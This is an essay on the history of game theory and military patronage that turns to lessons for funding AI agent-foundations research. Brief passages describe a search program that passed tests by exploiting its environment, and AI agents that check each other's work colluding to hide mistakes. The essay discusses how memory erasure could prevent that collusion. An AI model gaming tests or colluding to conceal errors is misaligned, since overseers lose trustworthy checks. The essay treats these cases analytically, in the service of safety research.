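Economists adopted game theory because it gave them a common way to state problems, not because it had predicted well. Giocoli leaves success with evidence out of his list of ways ideas win in economics, and quotes Milgrom and Roberts: "No mere fact ever was a match in economics for a consistent theory." With game theory, a specialist in insurance and a specialist in regulation could both write down who moves, what each person knows and what each wants, and could then read each other's papers.

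This common language was looser than the word "theory" suggests. Truthout's *The Role of Storytelling in Economics* says the new industrial organization "made it O.K. to tell stories rather than prove theorems". Economists could assume that two firms set prices independently, even if real firms would probably collude, and work out what followed. The historian Paul Erickson, whom Weintraub reviews, likewise describes game theory as a cluster of metaphors, notations and techniques kept together by accidents of history.

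Such a language has uses other than prediction. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022) argue in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* that a theory can also explain events or criticize other people's reasoning. The reputation models worked very well as criticism because they exposed a gap in McGee's argument. That criticism holds whether or not any real chain has ever bluffed rivals in twenty towns.

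The theory's clearest practical successes came later. In 1994 the US government began to sell radio licences in an auction based on proposals by Milgrom, Wilson and Preston McAfee. Bidding on every licence stays open until nobody wants to raise any bid. In the same decade Roth redesigned the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals, using an idea that Gale and Shapley had published in 1962. The subjects of modern empirical work listed in Pakes (2020) include markets where a central procedure of this kind replaces prices. These projects avoid part of Fisher's objection, because the designer writes the rules and so does not have to guess which game people are playing. Economists had put the theory into their textbooks several years before either system was running.

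## Did military money shape the theory?

Game theory was standard in economics by 1990, long after RAND had turned to systems analysis. American defence agencies had paid for much of the work that economists took up, and historians disagree about how much the money affected its content.

A patron can *sustain* a field by paying people for research they would have chosen anyway. It can also *steer* the field by changing which problems they work on, which assumptions they make or what they accept as a good answer. A contract alone does not show which happened, because a mathematician who proved a theorem about coalitions with Navy funding might have proved the same theorem on a university salary.

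### Who paid and who found a use

The delays in the table are rough, and run from the first results to the first substantial use.

| Episode | Who paid | What they wanted | What they got | Military use | Later users and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, 1944 | The authors' employers in Princeton, with an outside subsidy for printing | Academic research | Minimax theory, utility axioms, stable sets | Starting point for RAND | Statisticians, 1 year; economists, about 6 years for utility and 35 for games |
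| Nash's equilibrium, 1950 | Atomic Energy Commission | Mathematical research | A definition and an existence proof | Very little | Economists, about 30 years |
| Military games at RAND, 1946–62 | Air Force | A general theory of air warfare | Solutions to duels and attack-and-defence games | A few tactical studies | Few |
| Flood and Dresher's experiment, 1950 | Air Force, through RAND | Research of use to the Air Force | The prisoner's dilemma | None known | Psychologists and peace researchers, about 10 years |
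| Princeton's logistics project, 1948–72 | Navy | Cheaper logistics and good mathematics | Theorems linking games and linear programs | Linear programming, but hardly any games | Businesses, 4 years after the simplex method |
| Cooperative theory, 1953–69 | Navy and Air Force, for much of it | Long-range research | The Shapley value, results on the core | None known | Students of voting, 1 year; economists, about 10 |
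| Hidden information and credible threats, 1965–75 | National Science Foundation, Ford Foundation, the US disarmament agency; a professor in Frankfurt employed Selten | Help with the Geneva talks (the disarmament agency) | Types, repeated games with secrets, subgame perfection | None known | Economists, 10 to 15 years |
| Adoption by economists, 1975–90 | Mainly universities and business schools | Research and teaching | Reputation models, mechanism design | An analogy with deterrence | Governments designing auctions, about 15 years |

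Defence agencies paid for all or much of the work in five of the eight rows. This count includes the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex. Kaiser (2020) also counts it as a defence agency. Only linear programming became a regular military tool. Governments did eventually profit from game theory, but by selling radio licences. Britain's auction of third-generation mobile licences raised £22.5 billion, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie noted in the London Review of Books.

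### What historians have argued

Philip Mirowski gives the military a very large role. In *Machine Dreams* (2002) he argues that its patronage brought economists into contact with what he calls the cyborg sciences, such as cybernetics and artificial intelligence, which blur the line between organisms and machines. He thinks von Neumann was moving towards an economics of computation, which would study markets as machines that process information. Economists at the Cowles Commission and RAND instead kept their old picture of the rational individual and expressed it in more difficult mathematics. According to the Mises Review, Mirowski blames this partly on their attachment to Nash equilibrium, which von Neumann had dismissed.

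In his review of Mirowski's book, MacKenzie calls it a remarkable achievement as history but warns that it can read like "Whig history with the assessments swapped", in which everything leads to today's errors instead of today's wisdom. In Mirowski's account, the Air Force wanted answers it could compute, but the mathematical economists it supported became known for proving that an equilibrium exists without showing how to find it, so the military did not simply get the theory it needed.

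Sonja Amadae treats rational choice theory as a creation of the Cold War in *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003). She follows it from RAND into theories of voting and public policy, where it offered a defence of capitalist democracy against communism. In a later essay she quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who finds it natural to model a rational player as "a suitably programmed computing machine". *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013) finds a similar faith in rules among many Cold War thinkers. As Weintraub reports, the book traces this faith to the fear of nuclear decisions "too consequential to be left to human reason alone", but adds that these thinkers never formed a school.

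Arrow's theorem on group choice is good evidence for Amadae's argument, since it began with a question at RAND about whether a country has a utility function. But much of her argument is about authority, and who came to advise governments on strategy and policy. She could be right about that even if every theorem would have been the same under another patron.

Robert Leonard's *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (2010) traces the theory's origins to Europe, beginning with Central European chess and mathematics and moving on to the politics of the 1930s. In Weintraub's summary, Leonard shows that von Neumann used the theory of coalitions to grapple with the conflicts between individuals and groups that he blamed for Europe's collapse. The chronology supports Leonard, since the minimax theorem was eighteen years old when Project RAND began. But it doesn't contradict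 Mirowski or Amadae, because American patrons could still have changed a theory that began in Europe.

Erickson (2015) argues in *The World the Game Theorists Made* that game theory was "a common, flexible language" that each community adapted to its own purposes. Economists took up the utility axioms, military analysts took up zero-sum games, and psychologists took up the prisoner's dilemma. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, where he did some of this research, says that he accepted the importance of military money in the early years but wanted to explain the theory's later role within and between disciplines. A reviewer for the British Society for Literature and Science, however, concluded from the same history that game theory had "reliably disappointed its numerous disciplinary hosts".

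Erickson's view fits the table best, because the later users listed there took such different things from the theory. But it makes military influence harder to judge. If game theory never had a settled character, we cannot say that a patron changed it, only that a patron favoured some parts over others.

On another view, the funders simply paid for good mathematics. The Office of Naval Research had a broad mandate to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research" for the sake of future naval power, as quoted in Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*. According to Physics Today's *Cold War science*, half of the office's research money went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities.

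Vahrenkamp (2018), in *Nominal Science without Data*, gives a hostile version of this view, arguing that mathematicians in the military agencies supported other mathematicians, who built models for their own sake and used application as "only decoration". He notes that Aumann and Selten both earned doctorates in mathematics before becoming game theorists. The charge is plausible for Lucas's ten-person game with no stable set. But Vahrenkamp extends it to all of operations research, including linear programming, which businesses were using by the early 1950s.

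### The same dispute about physics

Historians of physics have argued about the influence of military money since 1987, when Paul Forman published an article on quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. Forman found that American funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting on the eve of the Second World War. Defence agencies supplied 96 per cent of that funding in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, even though, as Kaiser points out, the civilian National Science Foundation had opened in between. Forman concluded that the money had changed the content of the research as well as its scale.

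Stuart Leslie took the argument further in a 1993 book on MIT and Stanford. Hounshell summarizes the replies by Roger Geiger and Daniel Kevles, who objected that Leslie had not shown what path physics would otherwise have taken. In their view, military money had added generously to research already under way. Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics* describes a field that flourished and diversified under defence patronage, in particle physics as well as in electronics. Joan Bromberg went through the physicists' own papers for *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) and found that the people who worked on military devices were pursuing fundamental questions at the same time.

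Funding shares cannot show whether military money shaped the theory. When defence agencies pay for 98 per cent of a field, there are almost no researchers without defence funding to compare with those who have it. The same problem applies to *Contributions to the Theory of Games*, which the Navy and RAND supported between them.

Particular ideas are better evidence when we can link them to a specific military problem. In an article described in Physics Today, Benjamin Wilson traces the field of nonlinear optics to the hope, in the early 1960s, of shooting down missiles with lasers.

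Judy Klein makes a similar case about economics in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*. The Air Force and the Navy paid for a centre there to study the planning of industrial operations. Klein traces several features of modern macroeconomics to such research, including a shortcut called *certainty equivalence*. Suppose a factory must choose its output x before it knows demand D, and its loss is the square of the difference. If demand has average m and variance v, the average loss is

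E(x − D)² = (x − m)² + v.

The manager cannot change the variance of demand, v, so he should set output, x, equal to mean demand, m, as if he were certain that demand would be m. If demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, he should produce 100 units. The rule is easy to compute, but it assumes that losses grow with the square of the error, whether he makes too much or too little. A real manager may lose more from running short than from having goods left over. Here a patron's interest in planning can affect the form of a model as well as its subject.

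### Where the patrons' problems left a mark

Hounshell points out that a single nuclear exchange between two superpowers looked almost exactly like the simplest object in the theory, a two-person zero-sum game played once. This helps explain RAND's enthusiasm, but it does not show that the Air Force caused the emphasis on such games. They were the only games with an agreed solution, so mathematicians would probably have begun with them whoever was paying.

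The Air Force's influence is clearer in the choice of examples. Without it, few mathematicians would have spent years on fighters, bombers and the best moment to fire. Even then, Weintraub reports from Erickson's research, the mathematicians soon followed their own interests and moved from duels between aircraft to duels among three people.

Suppose three enemies take turns firing until one is left. A hits one time in three, B two times in three, and C never misses. A fires first, then B, then C. While all three are alive, B and C will aim at each other, since each is the other's greatest threat.

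A does best to fire his first shot into the air. B then fires at C. If B hits, A and B fight on with A shooting first, and A survives with probability 3/7. If B misses, C kills B, and A has one shot at C. A's chance of surviving is therefore

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.40.

A's chance of surviving would be 0.31 if he aimed his first shot at C, and 0.26 if he aimed at B. With A's best play, B survives with probability 0.38 and C with probability 0.22, so the worst shot has the best chance of surviving. This is an interesting result about power, but it is hard to see how a bomber crew could have used it.

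Patrons had more effect on the theory when its zero-sum part became a branch of optimization. Erickson calls this a "fundamental transformation" in what the theory meant. After the war the armed services had to choose among programmes on limited budgets, so they wanted methods for planning. The Navy funded a group of able young mathematicians to work on the link between games and linear programs, though the services did not create that link.

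The work on arms control is the best example of a funder steering the theory, because Aumann and Maschler built their theory of repeated games with hidden information to answer the disarmament agency's question. But Harsanyi already had his theory of types when the agency hired the group. And although the agency chose the subject, most of the results assume a zero-sum game, which the agency had no reason to want but which made the mathematics easier.

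### Work that did not fit the patrons' needs

If military needs had decided which ideas survived, Nash's equilibrium should have done badly, and at RAND it largely did. Weintraub explains that it suited planners poorly because they wanted to understand how real opponents decide, and questions of power, trust and knowledge kept coming up in their games with several players. The Nash program was tidy mathematics, but it moved these questions into a bargaining stage before the main game, and nobody knew how to model that stage mathematically.

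The resemblance between Nash's players and Cold War rivals does not show that the Cold War shaped his theory. His players each act alone and cannot rely on promises, and Martin Shubik told Erickson that choosing a solution concept is almost "an act of projection of self onto society". But von Neumann, who was far closer to the military than Nash was, preferred coalitions.

The Navy also kept funding cooperative theory without using it. If it had been steering the research closely, it would have stopped or asked for something else. But it still influenced the field, even when it asked for nothing specific, because it helped determine who worked in it. The logistics project, for example, drew Albert Tucker away from topology. Generous funding can draw researchers into a subject, and they then choose its next problems.

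Selten wrote his 1965 paper on subgame perfection in Frankfurt, before he joined the arms-control group, and it owed nothing to American defence money. Economists later used the concept at least as much as anything the Air Force had paid for. The patrons' influence is therefore easier to find in the subjects theorists studied, such as duels, logistics and arsenals, than in the solution concepts economists adopted.

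### Would the theory have survived without the Air Force?

Mises Wire's *The Schelling Question*, an attack on Thomas Schelling's work for the American government, calls game theory a "fiat" discipline and claims that without the Air Force's money for RAND, it would now be "a minor and happily forgotten episode" in the history of economic thought. The article is wrong that RAND was funded solely by Air Force contracts, since it had other sponsors too. But the larger claim deserves an answer, because RAND and the Navy did support most of the people who worked on game theory in the 1950s.

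Some of the theory would very probably have appeared without military money. Cournot found the equilibrium of a particular market in 1838. The biologist John Maynard Smith arrived at his evolutionarily stable strategy, a special kind of Nash equilibrium, without knowing Nash's work. According to Weintraub, he learned of it only when Peter Hammerstein, Selten's former doctoral student, joined his research group at Sussex in the 1970s. Maynard Smith knew some game theory, so his discovery was not wholly independent. Economists such as Akerlof also found important problems of private information without using Harsanyi's framework.

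Without military money, researchers would have been much less likely to study duels or develop a theory of long negotiations between secretive governments. They would also have been much less likely to form a community large enough to connect their scattered results. Economists might have developed separate theories of oligopoly, auctions and insurance, used different names for the same equilibrium, and taken longer to notice what the theories had in common.

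Military money may also have slowed the theory's progress in economics. Hounshell describes a similar argument about American industry, called *crowding out*, that defence contracts drew firms away from civilian markets. Without military money, some mathematicians who worked on duels in 1950 might have studied markets instead. But few economists wanted their help then, and universities without defence contracts would have had fewer posts to offer them.

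Comparisons with other countries can test parts of these counterfactuals. Selten's work in Germany shows that a good theorist could make a central discovery without an American military patron. Borel's notes of the 1920s show that French mathematicians had the basic ideas early, yet no lasting field grew from them. The Soviet Union had a large military and a planned economy, but its planners neglected Kantorovich's linear programming, so even an obvious need for a theory did not guarantee that the state would take it up.

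Comparing the United States with Germany, France and the Soviet Union does not isolate the effect of military funding. When Selten wrote, he could read twenty years of American work that the Air Force and the Navy had supported. The countries also differed in wealth, in their universities and in how many scientists they had lost to war and emigration. A comparison can show that military patronage was unnecessary for a particular discovery, but not how large the field would have been without it.

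Archives are better for finding out who raised a problem first. Letters and drafts can show whether a theorist had an idea before he met a sponsor. Morgenstern's widow gave his papers to Duke University, including a diary he had kept since his student days in Vienna. Weintraub describes how historians began to use the papers around the time of a 1991 conference at Duke. Grant proposals need more careful reading, because a mathematician seeking Navy money has good reason to mention naval applications even if they didn't prompt his work.

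The proposals that military sponsors refused may be better evidence of whether their money shaped the theory than the ones they accepted. The Office of Naval Research could not afford most of the worthwhile proposals it received. If it consistently passed over certain subjects, that would be evidence of steering, even if nobody told mathematicians what to prove. If the proposals it refused were much like the ones it funded, it was probably supporting mathematics in general.

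Interviews can fill gaps in the papers, but people often hear a question about Cold War funding as an accusation. According to Berfrois, when two historians of the social sciences said "Cold War", the people they spoke to "heard judgment". MacKenzie noticed that Mirowski had done no systematic interviews, although many of the people he wrote about were still alive. MacKenzie wondered whether Mirowski doubted that they would tell him the truth.

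Secrecy also limits the written record. Hounshell notes that RAND's public list of its research from 1946 to 1962 covers only unclassified work, and that a separate classified index from 1963 records a larger output. A historian who counts only the published papers will probably underestimate how much game theory RAND did for the Air Force's purposes.

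## What the history suggests to funders of theory about AI agents

Governments, companies and charities now pay mathematicians to study artificial agents, often long before anyone can use the results. Researchers in one branch, *agent foundations*, study how an artificial agent would ideally reason and choose, in the hope of making such agents safe. Its supporters often defend it by pointing to theories that found uses only later.

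*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses computer chess as a historical example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit, wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. In a 2015 fundraising post, MIRI added the examples of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out the theory of computation before there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability on firm foundations. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) added James Clerk Maxwell, who condensed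 hundreds of pages of Michael Faraday's notes into a few equations.

These lists omit game theory, so the comparison with its slow adoption is new, and neither side in the debate over agent foundations has had a chance to challenge it. The comparison is worth making because a list of successes leaves out failures, such as the Soviet neglect of Kantorovich's linear programming, and makes delays easy to overlook. One such delay, by MIRI's own count, was the forty-six years between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion.

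### A program that prices what it cannot prove

Soares and Fallenstein feared that people would build powerful systems that work in tests and fail elsewhere. Their example was a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that amplified a signal from a nearby computer, so the design would have failed in a room without a computer. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would explain in advance why a system should behave well. They chose problems that few others were studying, that mathematicians could start on at once, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

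Several of these problems arise because a program, unlike von Neumann's players, cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. For example, it needs a way to assign a probability to a mathematical statement that it has had no time to check. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed *logical induction*, which treats such probabilities as prices.

A contract might pay $1 if a statement turns out to be true. If the program keeps charging 30 cents for such contracts on a long series of statements, about half of which turn out to be true, a trader who buys them all gains 20 cents on each, on average. The trader's gains can grow without limit, while the trader never risks more than a fixed sum. Garrabrant and his colleagues required that no trader with a reasonably fast method can do this. The program's prices must therefore approach 50 cents, even if checking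 the statements will take centuries.

The proof that such prices exist uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as Nash's did in 1951. Let T(p) be the amount a trader buys at price p, with a negative number for sales, and suppose it changes continuously with the price. Replace each price p with

p + T(p), or with 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range.

By Brouwer's theorem, some price stays where it was. There are three ways this can happen:

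- T(p) is 0, so the trader does not trade.
- The price is 1 and the trader is buying. He cannot gain, because the contract never pays more than $1.
- The price is 0 and the trader is selling. He cannot gain, because he receives nothing for a contract that may cost him $1.

The program can therefore always set a price at which this trader makes no profit. Garrabrant and his colleagues extended the argument to many statements at once and combined all the possible traders into one. The result is a definite procedure, but it is far too slow for practical use.

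### Programs that read each other's code

Other work at MIRI returned to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two programs play it once and can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Both cooperate if they have enough time to search for a proof, although it may seem that each would wait for the other.

The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X, and both programs find the proof and cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, such a program finds no proof and defects too.

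In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) count this among the agenda's contributions to game theory. It gives selfish players a reason to cooperate in a single round, without a contract or the threat of later punishment. Alchian and Williams could not have used it in 1950, because neither could inspect the other's reasoning.

### A donor's verdict

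Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, published a long assessment of MIRI in 2016. MIRI had spent $1.65 million the year before and had only three researchers that summer. MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them about reasoning with unproved statements. Eight outside academics took part in the review, along with four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda.

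The reviewers admired one paper but found most of the work unimpressive. They compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had made limited progress and had little potential compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if *deep learning*, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years.

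Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000, though not the $1.5 million a year that would have let MIRI expand quickly. It was unsure of its verdict because few people could judge the field and because Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most favourable. It also credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right goals before most others did, and with drawing researchers into the field. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest so far. It came soon after a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson.

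MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, a donor could learn little about its progress from the review. Outside academics also did not review logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Game theory's early history is another reason for caution about expert panels. Reviewers praised the 1944 book, but economists hardly used it afterwards, and von Neumann, the best-qualified judge alive, called Nash's result trivial.

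Open Philanthropy later gave much more. It announced $3.75 million over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, after a leading machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. It added about $2.65 million over two years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

### Why MIRI stopped

According to MIRI (2024), agent foundations was a main focus from 2013, and research that needed more engineering took priority from 2017 to 2020. Soares described the aim of both as *deconfusion*, or learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He compared it to how later mathematicians made sense of infinity, which had baffled the best minds of 1700. He admitted that the new methods would not "sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon", and MIRI kept the technical details private.

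In 2024 MIRI closed its agent-foundations team and made policy and public communication its main work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes MIRI's explanation that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster" and called for governments to halt the most advanced AI research. MIRI changed course because it thought it had run out of time, not because it had decided that the problems were unimportant or the mathematics wrong. RAND, by contrast, gave up on game theory because the theory did not fit its problems.

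### Who pays in late 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The fund received more than 800 applications and supported about 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The projects range from mathematics and economics to cognitive science, so only part of the money pays for theory.

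The Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI agents can cooperate, has a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. Its grants list includes a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, where Vincent Conitzer works on the foundations of decision and game theory for AI. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the foundation invited proposals on the risks of large groups of interacting agents and said it expected to name the winners in the autumn.

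| Recipient or programme | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, from Open Philanthropy | $6.9 million in three grants | Awarded 2016 to 2019 |
| Conitzer's laboratory | $500,000 | 2021 to 2025 |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million | From 2025 |
| Research on groups of AI agents | Up to $10 million, in grants of up to $1 million | 2026 call |

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's money, about a fifth, so no single patron dominates the fund as defence agencies dominated American physics in the 1950s. But AI companies are helping to choose research on how to control their own products. To find out whether they steered it, a historian would need to see the proposals the fund rejected.

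### Thirty years, or one

Economists took about thirty years to make regular use of Nash's equilibrium. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional estimate of 65 per cent that "minimal AGI" will exist before 2028, according to the news site Digg. He means a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. If he is right, a theory that takes as long to be adopted as Nash's did will come into use long after the first such systems exist.

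That reduces the value of slow theory, but not to nothing. Suppose a funder thinks a theory has a 10 per cent chance of being useful within five years and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. If the funder also puts 65 per cent on having only five years, and 35 per cent on having thirty, the chance that the theory is useful in time is

0.65 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.275.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any theory that takes a long time to become useful. About three-quarters of the remaining chance comes from the case in which AI develops slowly, so the funder is mostly betting on that case. The calculation also assumes that a theory is worthless after the deadline. This may be right for a theory of how to build the first powerful agent safely, but people will need rules for markets and institutions full of AI agents for as long as such agents exist.

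Other results found a use much sooner. Abraham Wald used the minimax theorem in statistics within a year of the 1944 book, and Shapley and Shubik applied the Shapley value to voting a year after Shapley published it. In both cases, someone already had a problem that the theory fitted. A funder who expects powerful AI soon could look for theorists who can name someone who already needs their result.

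### What else the money buys

The armed services could be patient with game theory partly because the mathematicians they supported also worked on linear programming, which soon cut costs. A funder of AI theory might want a similar by-product. With an Alignment Project grant, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying an AI training method whose outcome should follow a known probability distribution. They plan to test it at a meaningful scale. More predictable training would be useful even if it did little for safety.

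The Navy did not plan its good luck, which began when Dantzig visited von Neumann. Funders can't order such meetings, but they can make them more likely by putting theorists near people who have decisions to make. This supports one of Open Philanthropy's 2016 criticisms of MIRI, that it had little contact with universities and very little experience with machine learning.

### Patience and a place to work

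The Navy paid for Princeton's logistics project for twenty-four years, while MIRI's work on agent foundations lasted about eleven, and its researchers then had no obvious place to go. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found a grant. The decision to close the team and his applications had also taken up much of his research time that year.

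Current funders are less patient than the Navy was. The UK AI Security Institute first said it would open a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026. In *The Alignment Project*, it now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

Even patient funders change their priorities. According to Prasad and Schneider, RAND's work in applied mathematics dwindled in the 1970s and stopped in the 1990s, after RAND had turned to social policy. Game theory survived because many game theorists had university posts by then. If MIRI's researchers had been spread over several universities, one organization's change of strategy would have done less damage to the field. Short timelines weaken this lesson, however, because a permanent post is of little use to a project that has to finish in three years.

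### A discipline that wants the theory

Economists took up game theory after Nash supplied a general solution concept, Selten and Harsanyi fixed flaws in it, and many economists had problems of private information to solve. Selten, an outsider in Frankfurt, could build on American work because most of it was public. MIRI kept its newer research private to avoid spreading ideas it thought might be dangerous, but this also shut out people who might have fixed flaws in those ideas.

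The Alignment Project has turned to economists who already have a working theory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* calls for mechanisms that will "direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria". Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT have a grant to apply the economics of rules and information to AI. One of their subjects is "memory design", which relies on a designer's ability to make an AI system forget.

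Erasing AI agents' memories could keep them from colluding. Suppose two agents check each other's work, and "cooperating" means hiding the other's mistakes. With the payoffs in Luce and Raiffa's prisoner's dilemma, a one-in-nine chance of another round is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, because each agent can punish the other for reporting it. But the designer can erase the agents' memories after every round, which nobody could do to Alchian and Williams. The agents then can't punish past reports, so each round is a game played once, and each agent does better by reporting, whatever the other does.

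The designer can also write the rules, as in the auctions and matching systems where game theory has worked best in practice. That makes the problem easier than the one the Air Force faced.

### How language models play

Experiments on AI agents are also cheap, an advantage that RAND's theorists lacked. Flood and Dresher's experiment had one pair of players. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, against one another and against fixed strategies such as copying the opponent's last move. They collected nearly 32,000 written explanations of the models' choices.

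Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end after each round, using 10, 25 and 75 per cent. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, and a lone defector got 5 while the other got nothing. If d is the chance of another round, cooperating with an opponent who punishes defection for ever is worthwhile only if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which requires d ≥ 1/2.

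Steady cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium when matches end with probability 10 or 25 per cent, but not when they end with probability 75 per cent. In those very short matches, Google's models hardly ever cooperated, as the theory predicts. OpenAI's models cooperated on more than 90 per cent of moves, and other players exploited them.

Elif Akata and colleagues, in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), had models play simple games for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once, much like the permanent retaliation Nash described in 1950. It did badly in a game with two equilibria where each player prefers a different one, and kept choosing its own favourite even when its opponent alternated between them. It did better when asked to predict the opponent's move before choosing.

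Both studies used models that are now old, and the training data for all of them probably included material on the prisoner's dilemma. The difference between companies' models is still informative. Given the same payoffs, they played in nearly opposite ways, so the payoffs were not enough to predict what they would do. Experimenters in the 1950s had the same trouble predicting people's choices from payoffs. With AI models, researchers can at least repeat the experiment thousands of times and change the training to see what makes the difference.

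### What faster proofs would have changed

AI systems now prove major theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If such systems had existed in 1944, theorists might have had, years earlier, Lucas's game with no stable set or Mertens and Zamir's result on chains of beliefs.

But few economists were waiting for either result. Nash had a short proof in 1950, yet economists took thirty years to adopt his equilibrium. They needed new definitions, such as Harsanyi's types, more than new proofs, and they also had to learn the theory.

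AI could also speed up some of this by searching for games that expose a flaw in a definition, as theorists did when they refined Nash equilibrium. It could help a newcomer apply a theory without years of training. It is harder to say whether AI can recognize a good definition. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but that does not show that the definitions fit the agents people build.

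Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that people could ask a machine for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning because probability theory defines the goal. Before that theory existed, asking a machine for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" would have been much harder. On their view, people can leave the proofs to machines once they know what they want proved. But the same AI systems also speed up AI research, so the theory may still come too late even if it is developed faster.

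### The case for paying and the case against

Supporters argue that this theory is cheap, since a few million dollars can keep a whole group at work, and neglected, since ordinary science funders are unlikely to support it. It may also suit AI agents better than people, because a designer can erase programs' memories or let them read each other's code. *Agent foundations*, a defence of the field by one of its practitioners, adds that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, so researchers can study it without experimenting on today's systems. Theory can also influence practice quickly. MIRI notes that DeepMind's founders took the completion of Legg's thesis, on a mathematical measure of intelligence, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI.

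Critics think the theorists are solving the wrong problems. Jacob Cannell, replying to MIRI's 2015 post, compared modern machine learning to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment. He thought that imagining unlimited computing power, as MIRI did to simplify its problems, could make them harder. He preferred to test weak systems and keep the safest designs as the systems grew stronger. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for exact solutions. The defence of agent foundations concedes that its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study, which makes progress hard to judge. Money spent on such theory also cannot fund experiments that could make existing systems safer now.

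Part of the dispute is about what the theory is supposed to do. Rice and Manheim separate four claims that its supporters make, and game theory's record differs greatly from one to the next:

- *The work has useful side effects.* Game theory did, since it helped turn linear programming into a subject for university mathematicians.
- *It clears up confusion.* Game theory did this for economists who studied private information, once they had Harsanyi's types. It took more than twenty years from the 1944 book.
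- *It allows people to build at least one system they understand.* The radio auctions of the 1990s are a fair example, fifty years after the book.
- *It predicts what any system will do, however people built it.* Game theory has never managed this for human players, as the experiments of Zhu and colleagues confirmed.

The last claim matters most to a funder who expects AI companies to keep training large neural networks that nobody fully understands. A theory of how to build a safe agent from scratch will protect people only if those companies agree to build that agent.
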